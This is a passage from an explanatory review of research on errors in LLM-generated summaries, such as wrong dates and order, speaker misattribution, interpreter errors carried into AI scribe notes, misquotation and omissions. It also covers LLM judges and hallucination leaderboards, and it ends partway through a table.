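Human annotators, guided by clinicians, checked all 15,891 events after the second step. They found 608 time errors, or 3.8% of events, in 50 of the 52 documents. Every event needed a date or label, so 3.8% is close to the error rate per opportunity to make a time error.

Only 21 errors were of any other kind, and 13 of these were changes of meaning, a category that includes lost negations, altered quantities and facts moved from one person to another. On the same documents, Gemini therefore made far more mistakes about time than about negation, quantities and attribution combined. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Gemini could keep the meaning of an event by copying its wording, but it often had to infer the date. The annotators also counted a date as an error if it was correct but less precise than the record allowed, which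 a reader might hardly notice.

In 151 cases, Gemini gave a date from the hospital stay or another specific date to a drug that should have been labeled "pre-admission". A clinician could then think that the hospital had started a drug the patient was already taking. Labeling a new problem "pre-admission" can be just as serious. One patient had been paralyzed for about thirty years but became depressed during the hospital stay, after his breathing got worse. Zhang's group point out that if Gemini had labeled the depression "pre-admission", the timeline would have hidden that it began in the hospital.

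An LLM judge rated 95% of events in the finished summaries as correctly placed and reported 262 errors, 257 about time and five about meaning. Gemini wrote the summaries from timelines that people had corrected, so the hardest part of the work was already done. A human annotator reviewed the 262 reported errors and confirmed only 39. If the judge missed nothing, more than 99% of events were correctly placed. But it probably did miss some errors, because the same model missed nearly all the wrongly dated home medications when it judged the timelines.

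Gemini could turn a correct timeline of dated events into a summary with few time errors, and most of the risk was in building the timeline. This suggests that hospital staff could check the timeline before a model writes the summary. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with asking for a summary in one step, so it is unknown how many errors it prevents. Their summaries were also long, about two-thirds the length of the originals. Shorter summaries would have to drop more dates and linking words.

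The study also measured whether events had the right date, which is not quite the same as the right order. An undated event during the stay was given the whole stay as its date range, so a summary could mention an undated fall and an undated change of medication in either order without the judge counting an error. A wrong date can also leave the order intact, in which case the mistake is closer to a quantity error.

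### Noticing two swapped events

Errors in the order of events are hard to find, even when the source is complete and a reader has time to check it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of Chinese and English fiction, with source texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some of the faulty summaries contained mistakes that models had made naturally. The researchers created others by telling a language model to choose two events in a correct summary and swap their order while keeping the text coherent.

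GPT-5.2-chat found 36% of the temporal errors, compared with 83% of the numerical ones. Several weaker models found no temporal errors. A model got credit only if it identified the specific mistake, so it could correctly reject a summary for a wrong name and still miss a swap in the order of events in the same text.

A wrong number is easier to find than a wrong sequence because the checker can compare it with one passage. To check a sequence, the checker has to find two passages, perhaps several chapters apart, and work out which event came first. Searching for either event alone turns up nothing suspicious, as with Mrs. Hale's swapped doses. The two people who validated part of the test set also found order harder. They agreed completely on numerical errors, but their kappa for temporal errors was 0.82, the lowest of the eight error types.

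*LongNovel* does not measure how often models swap events when they write summaries. Its annotators counted a reversal as an error only when it involved different people, and they did not count it as an error when a summary merged one person's actions into a single sentence. These rules would miss some errors that matter in a medical record, where most of the events that need to stay in order happened to the same person.

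### Losing time altogether

Summaries can also lose the order of events without reversing it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) studied this in systems that give chatbots a memory of long conversations. Some of these systems save the original words, and others save only a summary or a list of facts.

In An's study, GPT-4o answered 699 questions about ten conversations, each about 300 turns long and spread over several dated sessions. Of these questions, 321 concerned time. A second model marked each answer correct or incorrect. The table shows how the results depended on what the system had saved.

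| What the system saved | Temporal questions answered correctly | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| Original passages with their dates | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| Facts extracted by a language model | 31.2% | 28.0% |
| Original passages, standard search with re-ranking | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Original passages, standard search | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| A network of entities and relations (GraphRAG) | 7.5% | 13.0% |
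| A rolling summary | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Only the last five turns | 0.3% | 5.0% |

To make the rolling summary, a model compressed the history every 40 turns and kept the five most recent turns word for word. The summary barely helped with questions about time. GPT-4o answered three of the 321 temporal questions correctly with it, and one with only the last five turns.

It was not much better for other questions, so An's result is evidence of a general loss of detail, not only of lost dates. Part of the cause may be the method, which repeatedly compresses a text that is already a summary. Small and colleagues blamed a similar workaround for events appearing in the wrong order in hospital summaries. A model that summarizes the whole conversation once might keep more detail. GraphRAG's score is also slightly low because it used a smaller model to answer the questions.

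The rows with original passages suggest that dates matter separately from wording. Standard search with re-ranking did slightly better than the dated passages on questions that combined several facts (41.1% against 35.5%), but much worse on questions about time. This may be because An's main system gave GPT-4o the session date with every passage. That system also searched differently and told the model to reason step by step, so the dates may not explain the whole gap.

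The extracted facts also had dates, but GPT-4o answered only 31.2% of the temporal questions correctly from them, and dates can't help when the facts needed for an answer were never saved.

None of these scores measures how often a memory system reversed the order of events. "I don't know" and a wrong date both count as incorrect, although the first is much safer for someone who relies on the answer. But omitting a time detail can lead to a reversal later. The forklift summary contained no false statement about time, but it omitted the words "that morning", and the reader assumed the wrong order. A second model given only the summary could do the same, and without the original record it would have no way to find the mistake.

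## Whether summaries keep track of who said what

In a transcript, labels show who is speaking, and the speakers call themselves "I" and each other "you". A summary usually turns this into third-person prose, so a model has to work out who each pronoun refers to and attribute each claim to the person who made it.

Suppose Ana tells Ben in a meeting, "I told Carla you would send her the budget", and Ben replies, "I thought she already had it." A faithful summary would be "Ana has told Carla that Ben will send the budget. Ben thought Carla already had it." If a model writes "Ben told Carla that he would send the budget", it attributes Ana's words to Ben. If it writes "Carla already has the budget", it leaves out Ben and states his belief as fact. "Ben agreed to send the budget" is also wrong, because Ana made the promise and Ben has not accepted it.

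Earlier summarizers often confused who did what in a conversation. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied 150 short chats that linguists had written for research. Four versions of BART summarized each chat, and at least two annotators checked every summary. Depending on the model, 36% to 50% of the summaries had a factual error, compared with about 17% of summaries written by people. Naming the wrong person or thing as the subject or object of an event was one of the most frequent errors. Wang and colleagues explain that it is hard to follow who did what to whom because conversations scatter information over many turns.

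In one chat, a child called Freddie asks his grandmother Winnie when she will visit, and she answers, "Nanna has broken her leg". Winnie means herself, but one model wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg. Another model had extra information about which words referred to the same person, but it made more errors overall than plain BART.

### Two speakers with correct labels

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a more recent paper, researchers at the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 typed conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two annotators then checked each summary for ten types of error. Five concern speakers and whole turns (the dialogue level), and five concern the content of a single turn.

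The examples in the table come from a conversation about a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant finds one that comes with roasted beets and potato salad, and the person replies that it sounds "very yummy". The assistant then asks whether the person is in the mood for a homemade recipe.

| Level | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | "Very yummy" becomes the answer to the assistant's last question |
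| Dialogue | Missed turn | The summary leaves out the assistant's last question |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | The assistant finds the recipe very yummy |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The person becomes "she" |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | The assistant "began looking up a recipe" (it only said so) |
| Within a turn | Wrong linking | The recipe has "roasted potato and beet salad" |
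| Within a turn | Changed meaning | The person asks for steak and tofu |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | The person also asks for a side of greens |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The person was "probably" hungry |
| Within a turn | Missed conversation | The summary leaves out the potato salad |

In 24% of the summaries, Llama credited words to the wrong speaker, put turns in the wrong order, or both. It distorted a speaker's viewpoint in 20.8% and missed at least one turn in 29.7%. Llama never assumed anything about a speaker's identity, perhaps because the only names in the transcripts were "Human" and "Assistant".

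Errors within turns were more common. Llama linked the wrong things, changed the meaning or added something in 62% of the summaries. It left out some detail in 73.4%, but any summary has to leave things out, and the researchers call this category unrealistically strict.

Keeping track of the speakers should have been easy here, because there were only two, they took turns, every turn had the correct speaker label, and the summaries averaged about four sentences. A model has many more chances to misattribute a statement in a meeting where six people interrupt each other. However, Llama 3.3 is an older model and the annotators were fairly strict, so the error rates may be too high for the best current models.

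The researchers do not count viewpoint distortion as a hallucination, because its importance depends on how people use the summary. If the assistant says it looked up a recipe, it hardly matters whether it really did. But if a bank customer says they have repaid a loan and the summary reads "The customer has repaid the loan", the next employee may treat a disputed claim as settled.

Viewpoint distortion tended to occur at the start of a summary. People often began by explaining why they wanted something, and Llama stated their reasons as facts. Additions mostly came at the end, where Llama often commented on what a speaker had meant. Speaker misattributions were mostly in the middle. That may mean little, because the researchers counted every sentence except the first and last as the middle, which is at least half of a four- or five-sentence summary.

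Some errors in time order also changed who seemed to be at fault. In one conversation, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, and the assistant's suggestions included the sitcom *Last Man Standing*. The person explained only afterwards that they wanted talk shows. Llama's summary put this requirement in the original request, so the assistant appeared to have ignored it. In a summary of a customer complaint, the same mistake could make an employee seem to have ignored an instruction they had not yet received.

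### How well LLM judges found these errors

The researchers had four LLM judges check for each type of error separately. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
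| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |

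Three of the judges scored about 70% on speaker misattribution, which is too low for them to be used unsupervised. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries credit something to the wrong speaker, and a judge is right about 70% of the faulty summaries and 70% of the sound ones. It would miss six faulty summaries and wrongly flag 24 sound ones.

GPT-5 was the only judge much better than chance at detecting when a summary stated a source's claim as fact. No judge could reliably detect changed meanings. The researchers suspect that the judges accepted changes that the annotators did not.

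In another test, the judges had to decide whether a summary contained any hallucination. Given a basic definition of hallucination, they scored between 60% and 66%. Replacing this definition with the list of error types raised three of the scores by one to three points and lowered Llama's by three.

### Errors that enter before the summary

When people speak, software has to make the transcript first. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, traces how mistakes pass from one stage to the next in AI scribes, which draft medical notes. Speech recognition turns the sound into words, other software assigns them to speakers (diarization), and a language model then writes the note.

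Each stage can cause a different attribution error. Speech recognition might transcribe "my husband's kidney" as "my kidney". Diarization might assign a doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, making it look like a complaint. Even with a perfect transcript, a language model can attribute a daughter's claim to her mother.

Only the last of these makes a summary unfaithful to its transcript. In the other two, the error is already in the transcript, so comparing the summary with the transcript won't reveal it. A checker would need to listen to the recording or ask someone who was in the room.

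Errors in diarization, the labeling of who spoke when, can be common. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of live transcription software on 16 recorded meetings, each with three or four speakers. Excluding passages where people talked over each other, the software credited 22% of the speech to the wrong person. It often merged several turns into one. In one meeting, it merged four turns by three people and assigned them all to someone who had only said "Yeah".

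He and colleagues reduced the error to 17% by splitting passages where the voice seemed to change. They then let participants correct the software during the meeting, for example by telling it that Rosa, not Sara, had mentioned a risk. The software relabeled the passage and kept it as a new sample of Rosa's voice, which reduced the error to 10%. Relabeling passages without keeping the samples did not help, so most of the further improvement came from learning the voices better.

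GPT-4o simulated the participants in this experiment by comparing the software's output with the correct transcript and writing corrections. Real participants would have to notice mistakes while following the discussion, and they would see only a running summary, because reading the full transcript would distract them. He et al. found that GPT-4o sometimes made subtle mistakes in these summaries even when the transcript was right. A participant who tried to correct one of these mistakes could cause the software to relabel a correctly attributed passage, which would introduce the summary's error into the transcript.

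Software also has to work out how many people are speaking. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 systems that nine teams entered in transcription competitions. Miscounting the speakers was especially damaging because later steps relied on the count. One team's system, tuned to dinner parties with four guests, detected too many speakers in interviews between two people.

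Cornell and colleagues also tested how much transcription errors affect summaries. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize each system's transcripts of office meetings in about 200 words and told it to make clear who said what. GPT-4o then scored the summaries against the correct transcripts. Counting both wrong words and wrong speakers, the best system had an error rate of about 11% and the worst about 70%. Yet most differences between their summaries' scores were too small to be meaningful. Cornell's group see this as a sign that language models are very good at recovering from faulty transcripts.

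One of their tests suggests another explanation. The summaries' scores did not fall appreciably when the researchers gave every utterance in correct transcripts a random speaker label, but they did when the researchers deleted half the words. A model can often guess a missing word from context, but it can hardly work out from shuffled labels which of four to eight people made a proposal. Many attributions in the summaries of the shuffled transcripts must have been wrong, yet this barely affected the scores, so high scores of this kind are poor evidence that a summary credits the right people.

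The summarizer's instructions also mattered. In early trials that didn't explicitly ask Gemini to name the speakers, its summaries were so generic that their scores showed no link with transcript quality.

### What clinicians find in drafted notes

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used Abridge, a commercial AI scribe. Seventeen said they edited the drafts to keep the record accurate. Mix-ups between speakers occurred when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room. In one case, the draft assigned a spouse's transplant to the patient. In another, a nurse came in about a different patient, and the draft included their discussion of chemotherapy orders.

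ConText dealt with a similar problem in written notes by labelling conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient, but it depended on cues such as "mother". A husband who says "I had a transplant" gives no such cue, so only his voice shows that he is not the patient, unless something else in the conversation makes it clear.

The drafts also confused the clinician's views with the patient's. One clinician complained that a diagnosis appeared "as if the patient said it", which could lead a reader to mistake a professional judgment for the patient's belief. Other clinicians said the software dropped their hedges, so a diagnosis they had called possible became definite.

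These interviews show that such errors happen in ordinary practice, but not how often. Most of the clinicians had used the product for more than 50 visits, so they had seen many drafts. But they could describe only the errors they had caught.

An interpreter's version of a statement may differ from what the speaker said. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors end up in the notes that AI scribes write. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, using scripts that contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes. One passed on 11 of the errors to its notes (55%) and the other passed on 12 (60%).

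| What the speaker said | What the interpreter said | Product A's note | Product B's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: poor hearing, and ringing in the right ear | Only the ringing | Ringing, with "no other hearing problems" | Only the ringing |
| Parent: the child coughs at night and wheezes | Only the cough | Cough and wheezing | Only the cough |
| Clinician: take Tylenol every six hours | Every four hours | Every six hours | Every six hours |
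| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Only asked about the blood (the patient said no) | Denies both | Denies both |

The products passed on 18 of 20 errors in interpreting the patient's side, but only 5 of 20 in interpreting the clinician's. One possible reason is that they relied mainly on the English they heard, which was the interpreter's version of what the patient's side said but the clinician's own words. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Product A recovered the wheezing from the parent's Spanish.

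In the Tylenol case, both products recorded the clinician's instruction accurately, so Rabotin and colleagues did not count the error as passed on. But the patient heard "every four hours" and may take too much, and anyone who reads the note will assume the patient received the right advice.

Both products recorded that the patient denied having black stools, though the interpreter never asked about them. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, so a false denial could delay a diagnosis. Rabotin's group counted such cases as interpreter errors that the products passed on, but they could also be counted as fabrications by the products. Without them, the rates of passed-on errors would be 45% and 55%. With only 20 scripted errors, none of these percentages is precise.

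### Quotations in answers about the news

AI assistants have misquoted people and credited quotations to the wrong person even when working from written sources, where there are no voices to recognize and a direct quotation usually has a name beside it. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which its journalists reviewed answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalism site Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

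The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers that the same four assistants gave in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. The 12% is a share of answers, whereas the BBC's earlier 13% is a share of quotations, so the two figures cannot be compared to tell whether the assistants improved.

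The 12% also combines several kinds of mistake, including invented quotations, changed wording and wrong speakers. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", though the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. Perplexity changed a trade union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which has a similar meaning, but kept the quotation marks.

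Both studies tested answers to questions, not summaries of a document the user supplied. The assistants had to find their own sources and often combined several, which gave them more chances to mix up speakers. A model that summarizes a single witness statement does neither, so its error rate could be lower.

The assistants also presented opinions as facts, much like the viewpoint distortion in Llama's summaries. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that in the first round, ChatGPT and Copilot described proposed restrictions on assisted dying as "strict" and cited the BBC, when this was the opinion of someone quoted in the news. Among the answers that BBC journalists reviewed, the share with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in the first round to 3% in the second. The comparison is approximate because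 the two rounds used slightly different methods and some different versions of the assistants.

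## Whether omissions and additions matter more than misstatements

Most error counts support the view that omissions and additions are a bigger problem than misstatements, but counts do not measure how much harm each kind of error does.

### Counts of omissions

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians tried a summarizing tool from Epic at the University of California, San Diego. In their comments, they mentioned missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times and false information five times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes the tool had summarized.

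The tool's age may explain some of the omissions. It used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so it did not always have room for all the notes. The count of five false statements may be too low, because the study relied on what physicians chose to comment on rather than a check of every sentence.

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) checked summaries more systematically, using 1,049 Canadian court opinions in which experts had labeled the sentences that state the legal issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences make up about 8% of the opinions but two-thirds of the experts' summaries. Eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters summarized each opinion at the same length as the expert's summary. GPT-4o split the key arguments into single facts, and an LLM judge decided whether the summary stated each fact correctly, got it wrong or left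 it out.

Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28% to 47% of the key facts and got 3% to 6% wrong. They covered conclusions better than issues and reasons, so a reader might learn how the court ruled but not why.

A summary can't misstate a fact it never mentions, so the last column of the table divides the number of facts the summaries got wrong by the number they mentioned, right or wrong. The Qwen3 figures come from *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026), a follow-up on the same opinions.

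| Model | Missing facts | Wrong facts | Wrong facts as a share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.8% | 3.2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.1% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 11.9% | 17% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.9% | 10.2% | 23% |

Omissions outnumbered misstatements for every model, but by very different margins. Qwen2.5 7B left out nearly nine facts for each one it got wrong, and Qwen3 8B left out between two and three. The models may differ that much, but the follow-up also counted unsupported versions of a fact as wrong, which could have raised its count of misstatements. All these models are small, and the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

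AI scribes also omit more than they misstate by one measure. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested such products. It gave every company the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Of the 20 products that Supply Ontario approved:

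- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- 9 added something that nobody had said, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the statement "no masses found".

These figures count products, not errors. Every product processed the same recordings, so a single unclear drug name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. The mistake might then come from the speech recognition rather than the summarizing.

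All of these errors arose in procurement tests, so they do not show how common such errors are in patients' records. Doctors can correct a draft before they save it, which would make the final records better than the test notes. But drafts could be worse in practice than in the tests, because the companies processed the test recordings on their own. The audit warns that the companies could have run a recording several times or altered the notes, although they had to attest that the notes were unedited.

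Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a product could win approval with a zero for accuracy. The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum score but rejected the change in weight.

By contrast, omissions were less common than other errors in *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), where 45% of 120 AI-generated summaries contained an invented or incorrect detail and 36% left out a legally relevant event. The sources were video clips, so some of these errors may come from misreading images, which cannot happen when a model condenses a transcript. The 45% figure also combines additions with misstatements.

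### Counts of additions

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read 16 recent novels and wrote short summaries in answer to 814 questions about them. GPT-4o then checked every sentence. Of the errors it found, 95% were extrinsic (additions not supported by the novel) and 5% were intrinsic (contradictions of the novel). If summaries of records followed the same pattern, a check for contradictions alone would miss nearly all the errors.

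However, the method may have inflated the share of extrinsic errors. Each question came from an excerpt of about 4,000 tokens, roughly 4% of a novel, and GPT-4o checked the answer against that excerpt alone, although the models had the whole book as input. GPT-4o could therefore mark a true detail from another chapter as extrinsic because the excerpt didn't support it.

One result fits this explanation. In answers about the plot, GPT-4o rejected 73% of the sentences that matched none of the excerpt's main points, compared with 45% of all sentences. But invented details would produce the same pattern, so the true share of additions is uncertain. Deng and colleagues had good reason to use excerpts, since an existing method that gave GPT-4o the full book was right only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

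The 5% for intrinsic errors is a share of the roughly 44% of sentences that GPT-4o rejected, so it amounts to about one in 50 of all sentences. That is still more than the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found for hallucinations of every kind in clinical notes.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The number of omissions in a summary depends on what its reader needs. In Deng's study, GPT-4o sorted the content of each excerpt into central themes, supporting points and details. The models' answers about the plot included 87% of the themes, 52% of the supporting points and 25% of the details. Their omission rate is therefore 13% for a reader who wants only the themes and 75% for one who wants the details.

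The legal results depend on experts' choices in a similar way. ARC measures how fully a summary covers the key arguments, from 0 to 1. On the court opinions, the experts' own summaries scored 0.98 and the best model's scored 0.73. Elaraby and Litman also tested 40 scientific papers, for which annotators had rated each sentence's importance to a summary. The human summaries of these papers scored only 0.84, and the best model's scored 0.80.

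The smaller gap may partly reflect how the researchers identified the key arguments. For the court opinions, the standard closely matched the experts' own summaries, so those summaries were almost certain to score well. But court opinions are also harder to summarize, because their key arguments are a small part of a long text. Even two legal experts who rated how well the same summaries covered the arguments had an agreement of only 0.46 on the kappa scale.

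Rates of omission and misstatement can also have different denominators. Asgari's doctors reported an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate, but the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. More small talk between doctor and patient would therefore have lowered the omission rate without making the notes more complete. *DIAL-SUMMER* instead reported the share of summaries that missed at least one turn.

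An omission can also leave a reader with the same false belief as a misstatement. If an accident report says "The inspector first suspected arson. Laboratory tests ruled it out," and a summary includes only the first sentence, readers may believe the fire was arson, just as they might if the summary had misstated the test results.

| Summary | Type of error | What a reader will probably think |
|---|---|---|
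| "The inspector suspected arson, and laboratory tests confirmed it." | Misstatement | Someone started the fire deliberately |
| "The inspector suspected arson." | Omission | Someone may well have started the fire deliberately |
| "The inspector investigated the fire." | Omission | Nothing about arson |

Counting contradictions would catch the summary that says the tests confirmed arson but miss the one that mentions only the suspicion, which does almost as much damage to anyone under suspicion. Counting omissions would give the worst score to "The inspector investigated the fire," which accuses nobody, because it leaves out both the suspicion and the test result.

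Additions and misstatements can be just as hard to tell apart. "No masses found" in the Ontario notes is an addition, because nobody had discussed masses, but it can mislead a later doctor in the same way as a reversed finding.

### Which errors do more harm

A single wrong word can change a patient's treatment, as in the chart-review study's case of aortic stenosis. The study reports in its discussion section that the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but it quotes a physician's comment that describes the opposite change. Doctors often consider replacing a valve when stenosis is severe and usually monitor it when it is moderate, so an overstated grade could lead to unnecessary treatment and an understated one could delay needed treatment.

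The same physician also complained that the summary left out the results of earlier heart scans, which might have helped a reader notice the wrong grade.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing false information with missing information in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of the students' diagnoses, but the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Having no explanation therefore harmed accuracy less than having a false one.

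This supports the view that misstatements are more dangerous, but it concerns explanations, and leaving a fact out of a summary may do much more harm than leaving out an explanation. A student can work out a diagnosis without an explanation, but a doctor cannot work out that a patient is allergic to penicillin if the summary omits it.

False statements can also affect what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the researchers tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. The same researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), concludes that errors in such reports can distort people's memory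 and perceptions of an incident. This is a particular concern for witnesses and police officers, who may later have to testify from memory.

The effect may be weaker when people only read a summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people who talked with a misleading chatbot formed the most false memories. Those who read a misleading summary formed slightly more of them than people who received accurate information, but the difference could have been due to chance.

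None of these experiments compared a summary that misstated a fact with one that omitted it. Until someone makes that comparison, any severity weights for the two kinds of error in a test will rest largely on expert judgment.

### Reducing one kind of error can increase another

Developers cannot always wait for that evidence, because a change that prevents omissions may cause misstatements. Elaraby and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on 1,000 summaries written by a larger one. The share of facts missing from its summaries fell from 56% to 31%, but the share it got wrong rose from 10% to 12%. Because the new summaries mentioned many more facts, the share of mentioned facts that were wrong fell from 23% to 18%. The fuller summaries are better for a reader who can check each statement, but a reader who acts on them unchecked will meet slightly more false statements.

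Summaries can also become more faithful while including fewer of the key facts. Deng and colleagues compared the standard version of Qwen2.5 with one trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version included a share of the key facts that was about 7 percentage points lower, but its share of faithful sentences was about 13 points higher.

Human review could catch both kinds of error, depending on who does it. A doctor who has just seen the patient may remember discussing depression and notice that the note omits it, while a doctor who reads the note a year later has no such memory. The best time to find an omission is therefore before the note enters the record. Ontario's official guidelines told doctors to review the drafts, but the province's Auditor General found that the products were not required to make doctors confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to study whether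 future products could require this confirmation.

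## Whether stronger models make fewer of these errors

A type of error can become less common and still make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose an older and a newer model each summarize the same 1,000 clinic notes, and no summary contains more than one error.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any error | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Summaries with a negation error | 10 (1%) | 6 (0.6%) |
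| Negation errors as a share of all errors | 10% | 30% |
| Denials that the summaries mention | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Negation errors per denial mentioned | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Negation errors fell by 40%, but their share of all errors tripled because the other errors fell much faster, from 90 to 14. Whether the rate per opportunity in the last row rose or fell depends on the denominator. The newer model wrote shorter summaries that mentioned half as many denials, so it had fewer chances to get one wrong, but it was slightly more likely to do so each time. If the rate were calculated per denial in the notes, which are the same for both models, it would have fallen by 40%.

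A hospital choosing between the two models mainly needs the absolute rate, to work out how many patients will have a wrong summary. The share of errors helps a proofreader decide what to look for. The rate per opportunity is the best guide to how a model will do on records with many more denials than these notes, as long as the researchers say what they counted as an opportunity.

"Stronger" can mean that a model has more parameters, is newer, or reasons for longer before it answers, and the evidence differs for each.

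### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* compares a large number of models on the same summarizing task. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs it in three steps:

1. Each model summarizes a set of articles, with an instruction to use only the information in them.
2. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
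3. The model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that fall below 0.5.

The original version used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some models refused to summarize some of them, so Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 that every model accepted.

By August 12, 2025, 25 models had rates below 2%. The best had a rate of 0.6%, or about five faulty summaries out of 831, and the worst of the 25 had about 16. GPT-3.5 Turbo was in this group with 1.9%, as was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with 1.4%. These two models are years apart, but the difference between them is about four summaries and could easily be due to chance. Vectara cited this clustering at the top as a reason for replacing the documents.

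The August table is still useful for comparing model sizes within a family, because the smaller models' rates were high enough to tell apart. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Under 2B | 3–4B | 7–8B | 12–14B | 27–32B | 70B or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 20.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% | | | 5.0% (70B), 3.9% (405B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2% (0.5B), 15.8% (1.5B) | 7.0% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
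| Gemma 3 | 5.3% | 3.7% | | 2.8% | 3.0% | |
| Qwen3 | 3.7% (0.6B), 4.4% (1.7B) | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% | |

In the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, the error rate fell steeply as models grew to about 7 billion parameters and changed little beyond that. In the newer Qwen3 family, even the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, did well. That result may reflect the documents more than the model, since the same model got 23% of the key facts it mentioned wrong when it summarized Canadian court opinions.

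Newer models did not always have lower rates. Anthropic's rate fell from 17.4% for Claude 2 to 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, but DeepSeek's rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 5.5% for V3.1.

All these rates measure the share of summaries that are faulty, without adjusting for how much each summary contains. OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (version 002) had almost the same rate, 3.3% and 3.4%, but o1-preview's summaries averaged 119 words and Gemini's averaged 59. Per word written, o1-preview produced about half as many faulty summaries.

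### The harder test of November 2025

The replacement set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are technically demanding, such as a passage from the reference manual for a processor. When Vectara published the first results in November 2025, several models known for their reasoning had rates above 10%:

| Model | Short documents, August 2025 | Harder set, November 2025 |
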